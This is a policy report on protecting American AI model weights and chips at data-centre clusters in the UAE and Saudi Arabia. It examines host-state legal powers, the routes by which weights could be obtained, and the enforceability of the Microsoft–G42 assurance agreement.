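# Security assurances for American AI clusters in the Gulf states

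## What is being built in the Gulf, and why do model weights need protecting there?

Since 2024, American technology companies have agreed to place some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States in the Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Each houses thousands of specialised processors, most of them from the American company Nvidia, with their power supply and cooling. Engineers call a group of processors that work together a cluster, and companies state its size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The biggest plan in the region is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a target of 5 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in May 2025 and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Zanon (2026) estimates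 in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full size could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's present demand.

American firms go to the Gulf mainly for energy, capital and speed. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that sent researchers to the UAE in late 2024, lists the country's advantages as abundant power, fast construction and good connections to customers across the Middle East and the poorer countries beyond it. In the United States, the same firms have to wait for power from the grid, and the Department of Energy expects data centres to use between 6.7 and 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028. Nearly all the leading American cloud and AI companies told the CSIS researchers that they would rate the UAE at least as highly as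 the United States for new sites, provided that Washington kept approving export licences for the chips. The American government has its own reason to approve them, since a Gulf state that builds on American chips and software needs Chinese ones less.

The same CSIS report warns that hosting model weights abroad raises the risk of theft. That risk depends on what weights are and how a company serves a model to its users.

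### Weights and inference

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text. Developers set the weights by training, in which a large cluster adjusts each number a little at a time, over weeks or months, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all the money and skill spent on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, go into producing its weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer.

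Model weights are also small enough to carry. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, uses an internal system with a language model of 70 billion weights, according to *从石油到人工智能* ("From oil to artificial intelligence") on the news site UA.News. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Leading developers seldom publish the size of their models, but even a trillion weights in that format would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

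No one can recall a copy of model weights once it exists. When a machine is stolen, the owner can see that it is missing, and its maker can refuse to supply parts or repairs. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and the copy needs no maintenance, licence key or connection to the developer. A court can order a thief to delete the file but cannot confirm that no other copies exist. The loss shrinks as developers release better models, but the stolen model can still do everything it could do when it was taken.

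A copy of the weights also lets someone avoid the developer's safeguards. A company that runs its own model can screen requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone with the weights can run the model without these controls, and can train it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this matters more than it did because several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments have further reasons to want a copy. State-associated groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks, and a government that ran its own copy would not reveal its requests to an American company.

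Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. To produce each word of an answer, the chips multiply numbers derived from the user's text by a large share of the model's weights. Fetching the weights from another continent each time would be far too slow, so operators load them into memory on or beside the chips. A site that serves a model therefore holds at least one complete copy of the weights, and a busy site holds many, one for each group of chips that answers requests on its own. Encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk, but the processor needs the unencrypted weights to calculate with.

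A company could keep its model weights out of the Gulf by serving customers there from Virginia. The text would cross the ocean in a fraction of a second, and most users would hardly notice the delay. Companies host models locally because they lack capacity elsewhere or because their customers insist that data stay in the country. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has presented the company's spread of cloud regions as an advantage with customers who make that demand, and he summed up the growth of its AI business with the words "it's all inference, right?" CSIS reported that Microsoft's new sites in the UAE would do inference. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, an American software and cloud company, has said that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. If that happens as he describes,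 the weights of frontier models will be stored in Abu Dhabi.

Washington worries about the chips as well as the weights. Customers can rent chips over the internet from anywhere, so a Chinese firm might train its own model on Nvidia processors that never leave the Emirates. This would be a concern even at a cluster with no valuable weights. The defences also differ, because a licence inspector can count processors but would find it nearly impossible to count copies of a file.

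### G42 and its chairman

G42 (Group 42 Holding) is an Abu Dhabi group of AI, cloud computing and data centre companies that the Emirati government treats as a national champion. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also heads MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund that has put money into OpenAI's American data centres, and a wider set of state funds reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. So when G42 promises an American company that it will limit the Emirati state's access, the promise comes from a firm chaired by one of that state's senior security officials.

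G42's history explains much of the American unease. According to a *Wired* account cited by CSIS, the Emirati government and a state-controlled firm named DarkMatter spent years hacking and conducting mass surveillance, with targets that included journalists and activists. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. G42 also held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and ran its data centres partly on Huawei equipment. Under American pressure, it sold the shares in 2023 and scrapped Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed.

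The removal of the hardware is better evidence of a change than the share sale, because outsiders with something to lose saw it happen. G42 admits, though, that much of the hardware was already old. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the shares had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, and CSIS judged this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment.

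### Who does what at a cluster

Five roles matter at a site of this kind. A landowner provides the land. A builder constructs the halls, power supply and cooling, then usually rents them out. A chip owner buys the chips. An operator runs the machines from day to day, hires the staff, holds the administrators' passwords and decides who may enter. A model developer owns the weights and either loads them itself or licenses the operator to do so. One firm can fill all five roles, as the large cloud companies (known as hyperscalers) sometimes do at home. In the Gulf, different firms from different countries tend to fill them.

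Each firm is subject to the law of its home country, even when it works abroad. An American court can fine Microsoft for what the company does in Abu Dhabi, and American prosecutors can charge its executives. Everything on the site also falls under the law of the host state, the state where the data centre stands. The host state has jurisdictional control, which means that it makes the law there, judges disputes and enforces its decisions by force. Emirati police, unlike US marshals, can enter a building in Abu Dhabi with a warrant. The engineers who work there are also subject to Emirati law, even if their employer is American.

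In one arrangement, used at Microsoft's sites, Emirati firms own the buildings and Microsoft runs the computers inside them. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, alongside a contract on safeguards called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Both companies later told CSIS that G42 and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 MW, with room for something under 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. As of 2021, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna, and the Emirati state telecoms company e& owned the rest.

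The Emirati role is larger in Stargate UAE, the planned 1 GW cluster that forms the first part of the campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The research organisation Epoch AI judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres, that the chips "likely" belong to G42, with OpenAI as the user. If so, the American companies would own neither the buildings nor the chips, and the weights would be their main property on the site. OpenAI had still not signed a lease in mid-September 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tom's Hardware cites in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

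Reports differ on how far construction has got. An executive at a state AI company told the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and the newspaper's article, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, described the first 200 MW as almost finished. Epoch AI counted no working capacity in its entry of 18 November 2026, and expected the 200 MW in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. But its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war began, so the projection relies on old evidence from the site and on company statements.

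Chip supply may limit the project as much as construction. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. The Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that one gigawatt takes roughly 500,000. At that rate, the first phase alone would need about five years of deliveries, or somewhat less as newer chips draw more power and fewer are needed per gigawatt.

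The main clusters compare as follows.

| Cluster | Host state | Builder | Chip owner | Operator | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres | UAE | G42 and Khazna | Microsoft (likely) | Microsoft | 160 MW at three sites | Under construction in early 2025 |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | G42 | G42 (likely) | OpenAI and Oracle (planned) | 1 GW planned, 200 MW first | Under construction in November 2026 |
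| Humain's projects with US partners | Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Humain, for the chips it has a US licence to buy | Unclear | Over 6 GW planned, up to 500 MW of it with Nvidia | On schedule in September 2026, by Humain's account |
| Amazon's UAE region | UAE | Unclear | Amazon (likely) | Amazon | Three zones, megawatts unclear | One zone beyond recovery, two under repair in September 2026 |
| Amazon's Bahrain region | Bahrain | Unclear | Amazon (likely) | Amazon | Several zones, megawatts unclear | Offline since April 2026 |

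Saudi Arabia's AI build-out is still mostly planned. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build AI infrastructure and models. UA.News describes an agreement with Nvidia for up to 500 MW over five years. The first stage includes 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would fill about 36 MW by the Middle East Institute's rule of thumb. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 such chips, subject to conditions on security and reporting. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain wants more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. That would be a first instalment at most, since Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's single gigawatt at $37.9 billion. Amazon and Microsoft are also going ahead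 with their own data centres in Saudi Arabia, according to *OpenAI freezes mega-deal for Abu Dhabi data center*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

Bahrain's cluster is an older type, a general cloud region where Amazon Web Services (AWS) stored data and ran software for banks and other customers. AWS divides a region into availability zones, each a group of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep operating if one zone fails. A drone strike damaged a zone in Bahrain in March 2026, and a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region down. In September AWS admitted that it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not already moved, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic,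 2026) records permanent losses in the UAE as well. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### How strong a defence, and against whom

Security specialists grade the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer's defences can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs with a few days to spend, and SL2 covers a professional hacker working alone for some weeks against easy targets. SL3 defences should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the leading state cyber agencies, which RAND assumed would involve about a hundred people, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers the same agencies' top-priority operations, with around a thousand people, several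 years and up to $1 billion.

It is uncertain where the Gulf sites fall on this scale. When the CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre, G42 and Microsoft told them that its controls matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but doubted that commercial standards would be enough against state-backed attackers, in the Gulf or in the United States. A host state also has an advantage that RAND's scale largely leaves out, because the scale ranks attackers chiefly by skill, money and time. The UAE might be unable to mount an SL5 operation against a server in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi it would start with authority over the land, the power supply, the telephone lines and the people with badges.

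In the debate over these clusters, "state access" means that a government obtains the weights because of where they are stored. The host state might take them, openly by legal order or secretly through its intelligence services. A third state might also get them through the host, either because the host passes them on as a favour or because a local company with access has foreign partners that nobody has watched closely enough. China is the third state that American officials and legislators have in mind, and some members of Congress have warned of backdoor access for firms linked to its Communist Party and army. Chinese hacking that made no use of the host would be a different problem, since it could also target a data centre in Virginia.

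The UAE, G42 and the American companies have responded to these fears with assurances, which are promises about how they will protect and use the technology, together with any attached penalties and checks. When a company guards its weights in the United States, the police and courts that would deal with a break-in belong to a state that wants the weights kept safe, but in Abu Dhabi they belong to the state that the promise is meant to restrain. Penalties for a breach would have to come from abroad, as damages, lost licences or an end to chip deliveries, and they would come after the weights had been copied, when no one could undo it. Can a promise enforced this way substitute for legal and physical control of the site?

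## How could a host state get at the weights?

Public debate about the Gulf clusters tends to mix up diversion of chips, remote use of chips and theft of weights. A safeguard against one may do nothing against another.

### Chips, computing time and weights

Stealing model weights requires only copying a file. Chip diversion means moving processors to a place or an owner that the export licence does not allow, for example by reselling them to a Chinese buyer. In remote use, a barred customer rents the processors over the internet while they stay in their racks.

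Hardware inspections and customer checks can miss the copying of weights, which removes no hardware, needs no customer account and uses hardly any computing time. Diverted chips leave empty racks, which an inspector with a list of serial numbers can find. Remote use leaves accounts, payments and heavy computing loads, and G42 told CSIS that it checks its customers closely, especially those that train frontier models. But inspectors at a cluster in Abu Dhabi could find every processor in place, and only approved banks and ministries in the customer records, even if an administrator had copied a model for an intelligence service the week before.

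Control over chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights would fit in the memory of about 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Someone with a few dozen chips could run it for a small group of users, such as a cyberattack unit or a weapons laboratory. Serving millions of people would take far more hardware. A country short of chips would struggle to do that, but Emirati firms are buying the hardware.

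If chips were diverted, Washington could stop further shipments, and the missing processors would become obsolete within some years. It has no similar response to a leak of weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers several national security emergencies involving AI and concludes that the theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly weaken the American government's ability to respond.

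RAND's 2024 report, the source of the SL1 to SL5 scale, describes 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. That count comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND says the attacks range from simple tricks played on staff to a military takeover. Any capable intelligence service could try many of them, but a host state can also use law and force. It has five main routes: a legal order, entry to the building, pressure on staff, control of the site's services and construction, and open seizure.

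### A legal order

A prosecutor could order the operator to hand over the weights. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (38) of 2022 Promulgating the Criminal Procedures Law* (2022) lets a prosecutor search any place and seize anything that may help reveal the truth about a crime. Article 73 extends the search to devices, networks, information systems and computer programs "whenever the investigation so requires", and allows the prosecutor to send in experts. Under Article 76, the prosecutor can order anyone who holds an item to surrender it, and a person who refuses faces the same penalties as a witness who refuses to testify. The law does not require a judge's approval for any of this. Police get warrants to search a suspect's home from the prosecution service, and a prosecutor needs only the Attorney General's consent even to record conversations.

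These powers depend on a suspected crime, but Emirati law defines some crimes loosely. *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* treats content as illegal if circulating it would harm the country's interests or lower public confidence in a government body. A chatbot's damaging story about a ministry could arguably meet this definition, and an investigation into the story could then justify a search of the machines that produced it.

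The cybercrime law also shows how a state can override contracts. It allows the authorities to order people to correct, remove or block online content, and under Article 64 no contract, code of conduct or other legal duty excuses disobedience. Anyone who receives an order has three working days to complain to the authority that issued it and can then appeal to a federal court, which sits in private and decides within a week, but they must obey the order in the meantime. Managers who knowingly let their company break the law face the same penalties as the offender. These provisions cover online content and do not compel anyone to hand over data. The criminal procedure law has no equivalent of Article 64, but its rules on search and seizure exempt only what an accused person gives to a lawyer, with no exemption for duties to a business partner or a foreign government.

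Other statutes offer the operator little protection. The UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications* lets the authorities issue instructions to the telecoms sector in the interest of national security, and suspend or cancel licences. This gives them power over the lines into a data centre, though not over the files inside. The 2021 federal data protection law covers personal data, which model weights ordinarily are not, and exempts government bodies. Some data rules increase the weights' exposure. CSIS notes that health data must stay in the UAE unless the government authorises an exception, so a hospital that wants an American model to analyse patient records needs one that runs locally.

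The UAE's domestic intelligence service, the State Security Apparatus, has the least visible powers. The government has never published the 2003 law that governs it, and outsiders know the text from a copy that a campaign group for Emirati detainees obtained. MENA Rights Group, a human rights organisation, analysed that copy in *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022). According to its analysis, the service answers only to the president and may investigate any activity that harms the economy. It can open offices inside companies the government has invested in. Its head can hold a suspect for up to 90 days before a prosecutor takes over, and can deport foreign suspects.

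The service can also demand any files it considers necessary, but the duty to cooperate falls on "governmental, federal, local or other authorities", so it might not cover an American operator. A partly state-owned landlord is more exposed, since the service could place its own office there. MENA Rights Group campaigns against the service's abuses. The government amended the law in 2011 without publishing the changes, so the current rules may differ from the copy quoted here.

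Putting a cluster in a free zone, a district with special business rules, would give the weights little extra protection from the state. The UAE's two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre, have their own civil and commercial law and English-language courts, but federal criminal law still applies there. Abu Dhabi Global Market publishes the UAE government's cybercrime decree on its own website. Microsoft and G42 could take a contract dispute to a free-zone court, but that would not stop a federal prosecutor from searching a server hall.

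A foreign operator's head office in the United States could refuse to hand over the weights, because Emirati police cannot reach it. Its staff in Abu Dhabi would risk punishment for refusing, so the operator might arrange in advance for them to have no access to the weights and so be unable to comply.

Telling Washington about an order is also risky. The criminal procedure law binds officials and others who take part in an investigation to secrecy. Article 63 also punishes anyone who learns about searched items through the search and passes the information to a third party "lacking the capacity" to receive it. An Emirati court would decide whether an American parent company, or the US Commerce Department, has that capacity. The risk is greater at a partly state-owned company. The cybercrime law treats any firm in which a government body holds at least 25 percent as a government entity, and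 sets a minimum of seven years in prison for leaking such an entity's confidential data. Khazna may qualify because the state telecoms company e& has a stake in it, though the law is unclear on whether a stake held through another company counts.

Saudi Arabia has broadly similar powers. Its criminal procedure law allows investigators to search places and seize items connected with a suspected crime, and its Presidency of State Security, created in 2017, answers directly to the king. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator consulted the public on a draft law under which foreign law could govern the data in certain data centres in the country. Unless the government enacts and honours such a law, weights at a Saudi site will face much the same legal risk as weights in Abu Dhabi.

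### The building and the people in it

A host state could get into a server hall through the building's owner as well as with a search warrant. G42 and Khazna own buildings at Microsoft's Emirati sites, and these need electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners and guards every day. Some of these people may work for companies that would find it hard to refuse a request from the security services. A visitor could steal a drive, plant a device or search through discarded equipment. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists all three in its summary of RAND's categories.

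An operator can prevent much of this by hiring its own guards, monitoring the data halls from abroad and letting nobody work alone near the machines. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to someone without the key, but it does not protect the weights in use on a running server.

Pressure on employees may be more effective than a break-in, since an administrator already has legitimate access. Under the cybercrime law, anyone who takes a company's confidential data without permission faces at least five years in prison. That should discourage an employee who wants to sell weights, but much less so if the state's own security service asked for the copy. The service could offer money or a career, or threaten a foreign engineer, who might have family in the country, with detention or deportation. RAND advises developers to authorise fewer people to access weights and to set up programmes against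 insider threats. In the Gulf, this implies that only staff who live elsewhere should be able to copy weights. The state could still put pressure on them through relatives or property in the country, but that would take more effort and leave more people in a position to report it.

Background checks help less in Abu Dhabi than in America. Data centres there recruit from many countries, and an American employer cannot easily look into a contractor's past in each of them.

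### Power, telecoms and construction

A host state could not get the weights by cutting off a site's electricity. A server's working memory loses its contents when the power fails, so a sudden cut may even destroy the unencrypted copy held there. But control of the electricity would give the host bargaining power, since it could let the site run at full capacity only while the operator cooperates.

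Telephone and data lines matter more for secrecy. The state owns shares in the telecoms companies, which the telecoms law entrusts to the Emirates Investment Authority, a government investment fund. Proper encryption stops a carrier from reading the traffic on its lines, but the carrier can still see how much there is and interrupt it. An American company that monitors its Gulf site from Virginia depends on those lines for its cameras, alarms and access logs. If the connection fails for an hour, staff in Virginia may be unable to tell an ordinary fault from the start of an intrusion. An independent satellite link would help, but the host has to license it.

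Construction gives a host state a longer opportunity, because builders can hide equipment in walls, cabling or control systems before the operator moves in. That equipment is much harder to detect once the building is finished. In the 1980s American inspectors discovered that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow, and the United States eventually rebuilt its upper floors. An AI developer could protect itself by inspecting a site throughout construction and bringing in its own servers and network equipment.

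Suppliers may also involve a third state. In February 2024, e& agreed to keep working with the Chinese company Huawei on the energy efficiency of its networks and data centres. CSIS could not determine from public statements whether this work would affect data centres that American companies operate in the UAE.

### Seizure in a crisis

A host state could also take over the site openly, during a war or after a break with Washington, either with soldiers or through legal process. Emirati prosecutors can trace and freeze assets they suspect are connected to a crime, according to *Federal Law No. 38/2022 on Criminal Procedure*, a note by the law firm Horizons & Co.

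A government that seizes a site no longer has a reputation for reliability to protect, so the threat of losing future chip deliveries would have less effect on it. Open seizure might still yield less than quiet theft, because an operator with some warning could delete the weights from abroad, and once the machines lost power only the encrypted copies would remain. The state would keep the processors and the buildings. A developer that fears seizure therefore needs a way to erase its models quickly and the authority to do so without waiting for a partner's consent.

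### How different is a site in the United States?

The American government also has prosecutors, police and spies who could reach weights stored in Virginia. Investigators can search a data centre with a judge's warrant, and in national security cases they can serve secret orders that forbid the company to tell anyone. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018 they can also demand data that an American provider controls abroad. Emirati customers of American cloud companies worry about this access to their data, just as American developers worry about Abu Dhabi's access to their weights. G42 representatives told CSIS that software from its subsidiary Core42 encrypts customers' data on Microsoft's cloud, so that a foreign government with a legal claim on the provider would receive only unreadable files.

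Weights stored in Abu Dhabi remain subject to American legal power and also come under the UAE government's. The company has fewer ways to resist the UAE government. When the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple publicly refused and challenged the order, and the government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. In the UAE, according to MENA Rights Group, the executive appoints the judges of the courts that hear state security cases. American presidents also appoint federal judges, but the Senate must confirm them and they serve for life.

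Foreign spies can hack a developer or bribe an engineer in San Francisco whether or not there is a data center in Abu Dhabi. Software flaws and chip defects do not depend on the location either, because the same suppliers serve both the United States and the UAE. A Gulf site increases these risks only by holding another copy of the weights and employing more people who can reach it.

The larger difference is in who helps with the defence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, concludes that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. It proposes sharing classified warnings with AI companies, vetting staff and adopting a national strategy to deter theft. Several of the writers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and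 could profit from some of the proposals, but the case for government help does not depend on those services. American agencies can warn a company in Abu Dhabi too, but they need Emirati permission to search a building or question a suspect there, and they are unlikely to get it if the host state is the suspect.

Putting a cluster in the Gulf therefore adds five risks: a second government with legal power over the weights, the loss of a friendly police force, local staff whom that government can detain or deport, landlords and carriers with ties to it, and the possibility of seizure.

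### Routes and safeguards

Five kinds of safeguard might reduce these risks. A contract binds companies to behave in a certain way. An export licence makes the supply of American chips conditional on good behaviour. Inspection lets outsiders check the site. Technology such as encryption can limit what people there can copy. With immunity, the host state gives up some of its legal power over the site, as states do for foreign embassies. At best, they could do the following against each route.

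| Route | Contract | Export licence | Inspection | Technology | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Oblige the operator to object and give notice | Threaten the host's chip supply | Unlikely to reveal a secret order | Leave local staff with nothing to hand over | Bar the order, if the host keeps its word |
| Entry to the building | Reserve entry to the operator's staff | Require guards and access records | Find signs of entry | Keep the weights unreadable to an intruder | Keep the police out, if the host keeps its word |
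| Pressure on staff | Limit who may reach the weights | Require background checks | Show who has access | Require approval from abroad for any copying | Protect staff from arrest, if it covers them |
| Power, telecoms and construction | Give the operator a say over suppliers | Exclude named suppliers | Find hidden equipment during building work | Encrypt traffic and reveal tampering | Little effect |
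| Seizure in a crisis | Little effect | Threaten losses the host may already accept | Little effect | Erase the weights first, given some warning | Little effect once the host breaks its word |

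## What did Microsoft and G42 promise, and who can enforce it?

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 on 15 April 2024. In return, it received a minority stake and a seat on G42's board for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other core systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Much of the investment will therefore return to Microsoft as fees, as Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out. G42's other shareholders include the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to Alper and Bing's *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Reuters, 2024).

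The Biden administration did much to arrange Microsoft's deal with G42. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* traces it to White House meetings in 2023, where national security aides asked technology executives how to draw foreign firms closer to the United States. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships. In June 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reported that the administration liked the deal because it pushed Huawei out of G42.

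### A contract between two companies

The companies wrote their promises into the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), which, despite its name, is a contract between G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft's announcement called it binding and said the companies had developed it "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". In May 2024 Reuters interviewed Smith and other Microsoft executives for *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, which appeared in Free Malaysia Today. It reported that each company had to give security assurances to its own government, and that no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology.

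Washington therefore had an assurance from Microsoft, which it can fine or refuse a licence. The Emirati government promised nothing in the IGAA. A 2024 article in BTW Media, a technology trade site, said the companies were working under the contract with "support and oversight" from both governments, but neither government has explained what that oversight involves.

Smith told The New York Times that Americans naturally wanted a trusted US company to guard their most important technology. But a month earlier, a US cybersecurity review board had sharply criticised his company, Microsoft, over a hack in which Chinese attackers accessed the data of senior American officials.

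The companies have not published the IGAA. Its known terms come from interviews and from Microsoft's descriptions, including one in a November 2025 post about the company's investments in the UAE.

| Known term | Source |
|---|---|
| G42 stops using Huawei equipment | The New York Times |
| G42 asks permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times |
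| G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | The New York Times |
| Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology | The New York Times |
| G42 checks who its customers are ("know your customer") | Free Malaysia Today, Microsoft |
| G42 does not let Chinese firms train AI models with the technology | Free Malaysia Today |
| G42 complies with US regulations as they change | Free Malaysia Today |
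| Both companies meet or exceed US standards in areas such as cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and data protection | Microsoft |
| Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 | Free Malaysia Today |

Most of these terms concern China, or what G42 does as Microsoft's customer and reseller. They would matter if G42 rented chips to a Chinese laboratory or built a spying tool on Azure. None deals with an Emirati warrant for the weights. The rule on sharing covers "other" governments and militaries, and it is unclear whether that includes the UAE's own. The surveillance ban should limit what G42 does for Emirati security agencies, but it would not stop an agency from acting without G42.

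The term on changing regulations may prove the most useful to Washington, because if the Commerce Department tightens its rules, G42's duties tighten too, with no need to renegotiate the contract. Those duties could also loosen whenever an administration relaxed the rules.

### Two phases and a vault

The companies planned the partnership in two phases. In the first, G42 would use computing power in Microsoft's Emirati data centre and sell Microsoft services that run on it, while Microsoft kept the underlying technology. Smith told Reuters that the second phase could involve exporting advanced chips and model weights, but he gave no firm date. The New York Times had reported in April that the companies had not yet negotiated this phase, and that it could transfer some of Microsoft's AI technology to G42. Raimondo said that month that the agreement "does not authorize the transfer" of AI models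 or processors.

Chips already needed an export licence at that point, but no American regulation restricted the export of AI models or their weights. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was advancing a bipartisan bill to change that. If Microsoft had shipped weights to Abu Dhabi in the summer of 2024, the main restraints would have been its own contract and its wish to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. Smith described the government's approval process as "informal" and said it was fairly clear whether Raimondo approved of something.

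The method for protecting the weights was still unsettled. Smith said that nobody could yet keep them encrypted while a model was running, and that the promising techniques were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", as he called it, in which Microsoft would physically separate the part of a data centre that held the chips and weights from the rest of the building and restrict who could enter it.

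An inner vault would make it harder, in some ways, for a host state to get to the weights. The landlord's maintenance staff could work without coming near the servers, and an intruder would have to get past a second set of guards and cameras. But the state could use a warrant to enter the vault just as it could the rest of the building, and the few people with keys would become obvious targets for pressure. Smith presented the vault as one of several options, and Microsoft has not said whether it built one.

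### From a breach to a penalty

Microsoft said in the same Reuters report that it can impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries if G42 breaks the agreement. Arbitration is a private hearing before one or more arbitrators, whose decision is binding, much like a court judgment. Microsoft chose arbitration to avoid relying on the Emirati legal system.

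Suppose that G42 rented Microsoft's technology to a Chinese company to train a model. Microsoft would need evidence, which its audits and G42's customer records could supply. It would then bring a claim in London, where the arbitrators could order G42 to pay. If G42 refused, Microsoft could take the decision to courts in countries where G42 owns property. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. G42 does business in several of these countries. It has trained models in California and Texas with Cerebras, an American chip company, according to Albergotti (2024) on the news site Semafor. An American court could order the sale of whatever G42 itself owns there.

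The remedy suits this kind of breach reasonably well, because computing time has a market price and a penalty can be set well above it. Microsoft runs the machines, so it could presumably also cut off the customer long before the arbitrators met.

Arbitration would be much less useful if a model were stolen, because a payment would leave the copy with the thief, and arbitrators cannot search a ministry in Abu Dhabi for it. Microsoft would also have to prove that G42 was responsible. If an intelligence officer pressured a technician into handing over the weights, G42 might not have broken any promise, unless it had guaranteed the weights against theft by anyone. If G42 handed them over under a prosecutor's order, it could argue that it had obeyed the law, which many commercial contracts accept as an excuse. The IGAA may do the same, but its text is unpublished. Emirati secrecy rules on criminal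 investigations might also keep the main witnesses from testifying in London.

The contract does not bind the Emirati state, which did not sign it. *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), by the staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes G42 as a firm "under the control" of the UAE government. Even so, a court would probably not make the state pay G42's debts. Judges ordinarily treat a state-linked company as separate from the state, and immunity protects much state property abroad. If the government took the model weights, Microsoft could win its case against G42 and still have no claim on the government.

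The US government did not sign the IGAA. A contract can give outsiders the right to enforce it, but neither company has said that the IGAA gives the US government that right. Without that right, American officials would have to use their own powers, chiefly over export licences, and leave Microsoft to enforce the contract's penalties.

Microsoft would have several reasons to hesitate before enforcing G42's promises. It owns part of G42, so a heavy penalty would reduce the value of its stake. It relies on G42's group for its buildings in the UAE. Microsoft plans to have invested $15.2 billion in the country between 2023 and the end of 2029, and it would have to keep working there after a dispute. A claim over stolen weights would also mean admitting the loss to customers and to any other developers whose models were stolen.

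Microsoft needs Washington's permission to send chips abroad and could lose it by hiding a breach. According to CSIS, G42's documents list notifying the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of non-compliance among the export-licence requirements. Microsoft would probably report a serious breach to the Commerce Department before starting a public fight with G42. Its oversight is therefore credible more because it fears the American regulator than because of arbitration in London.

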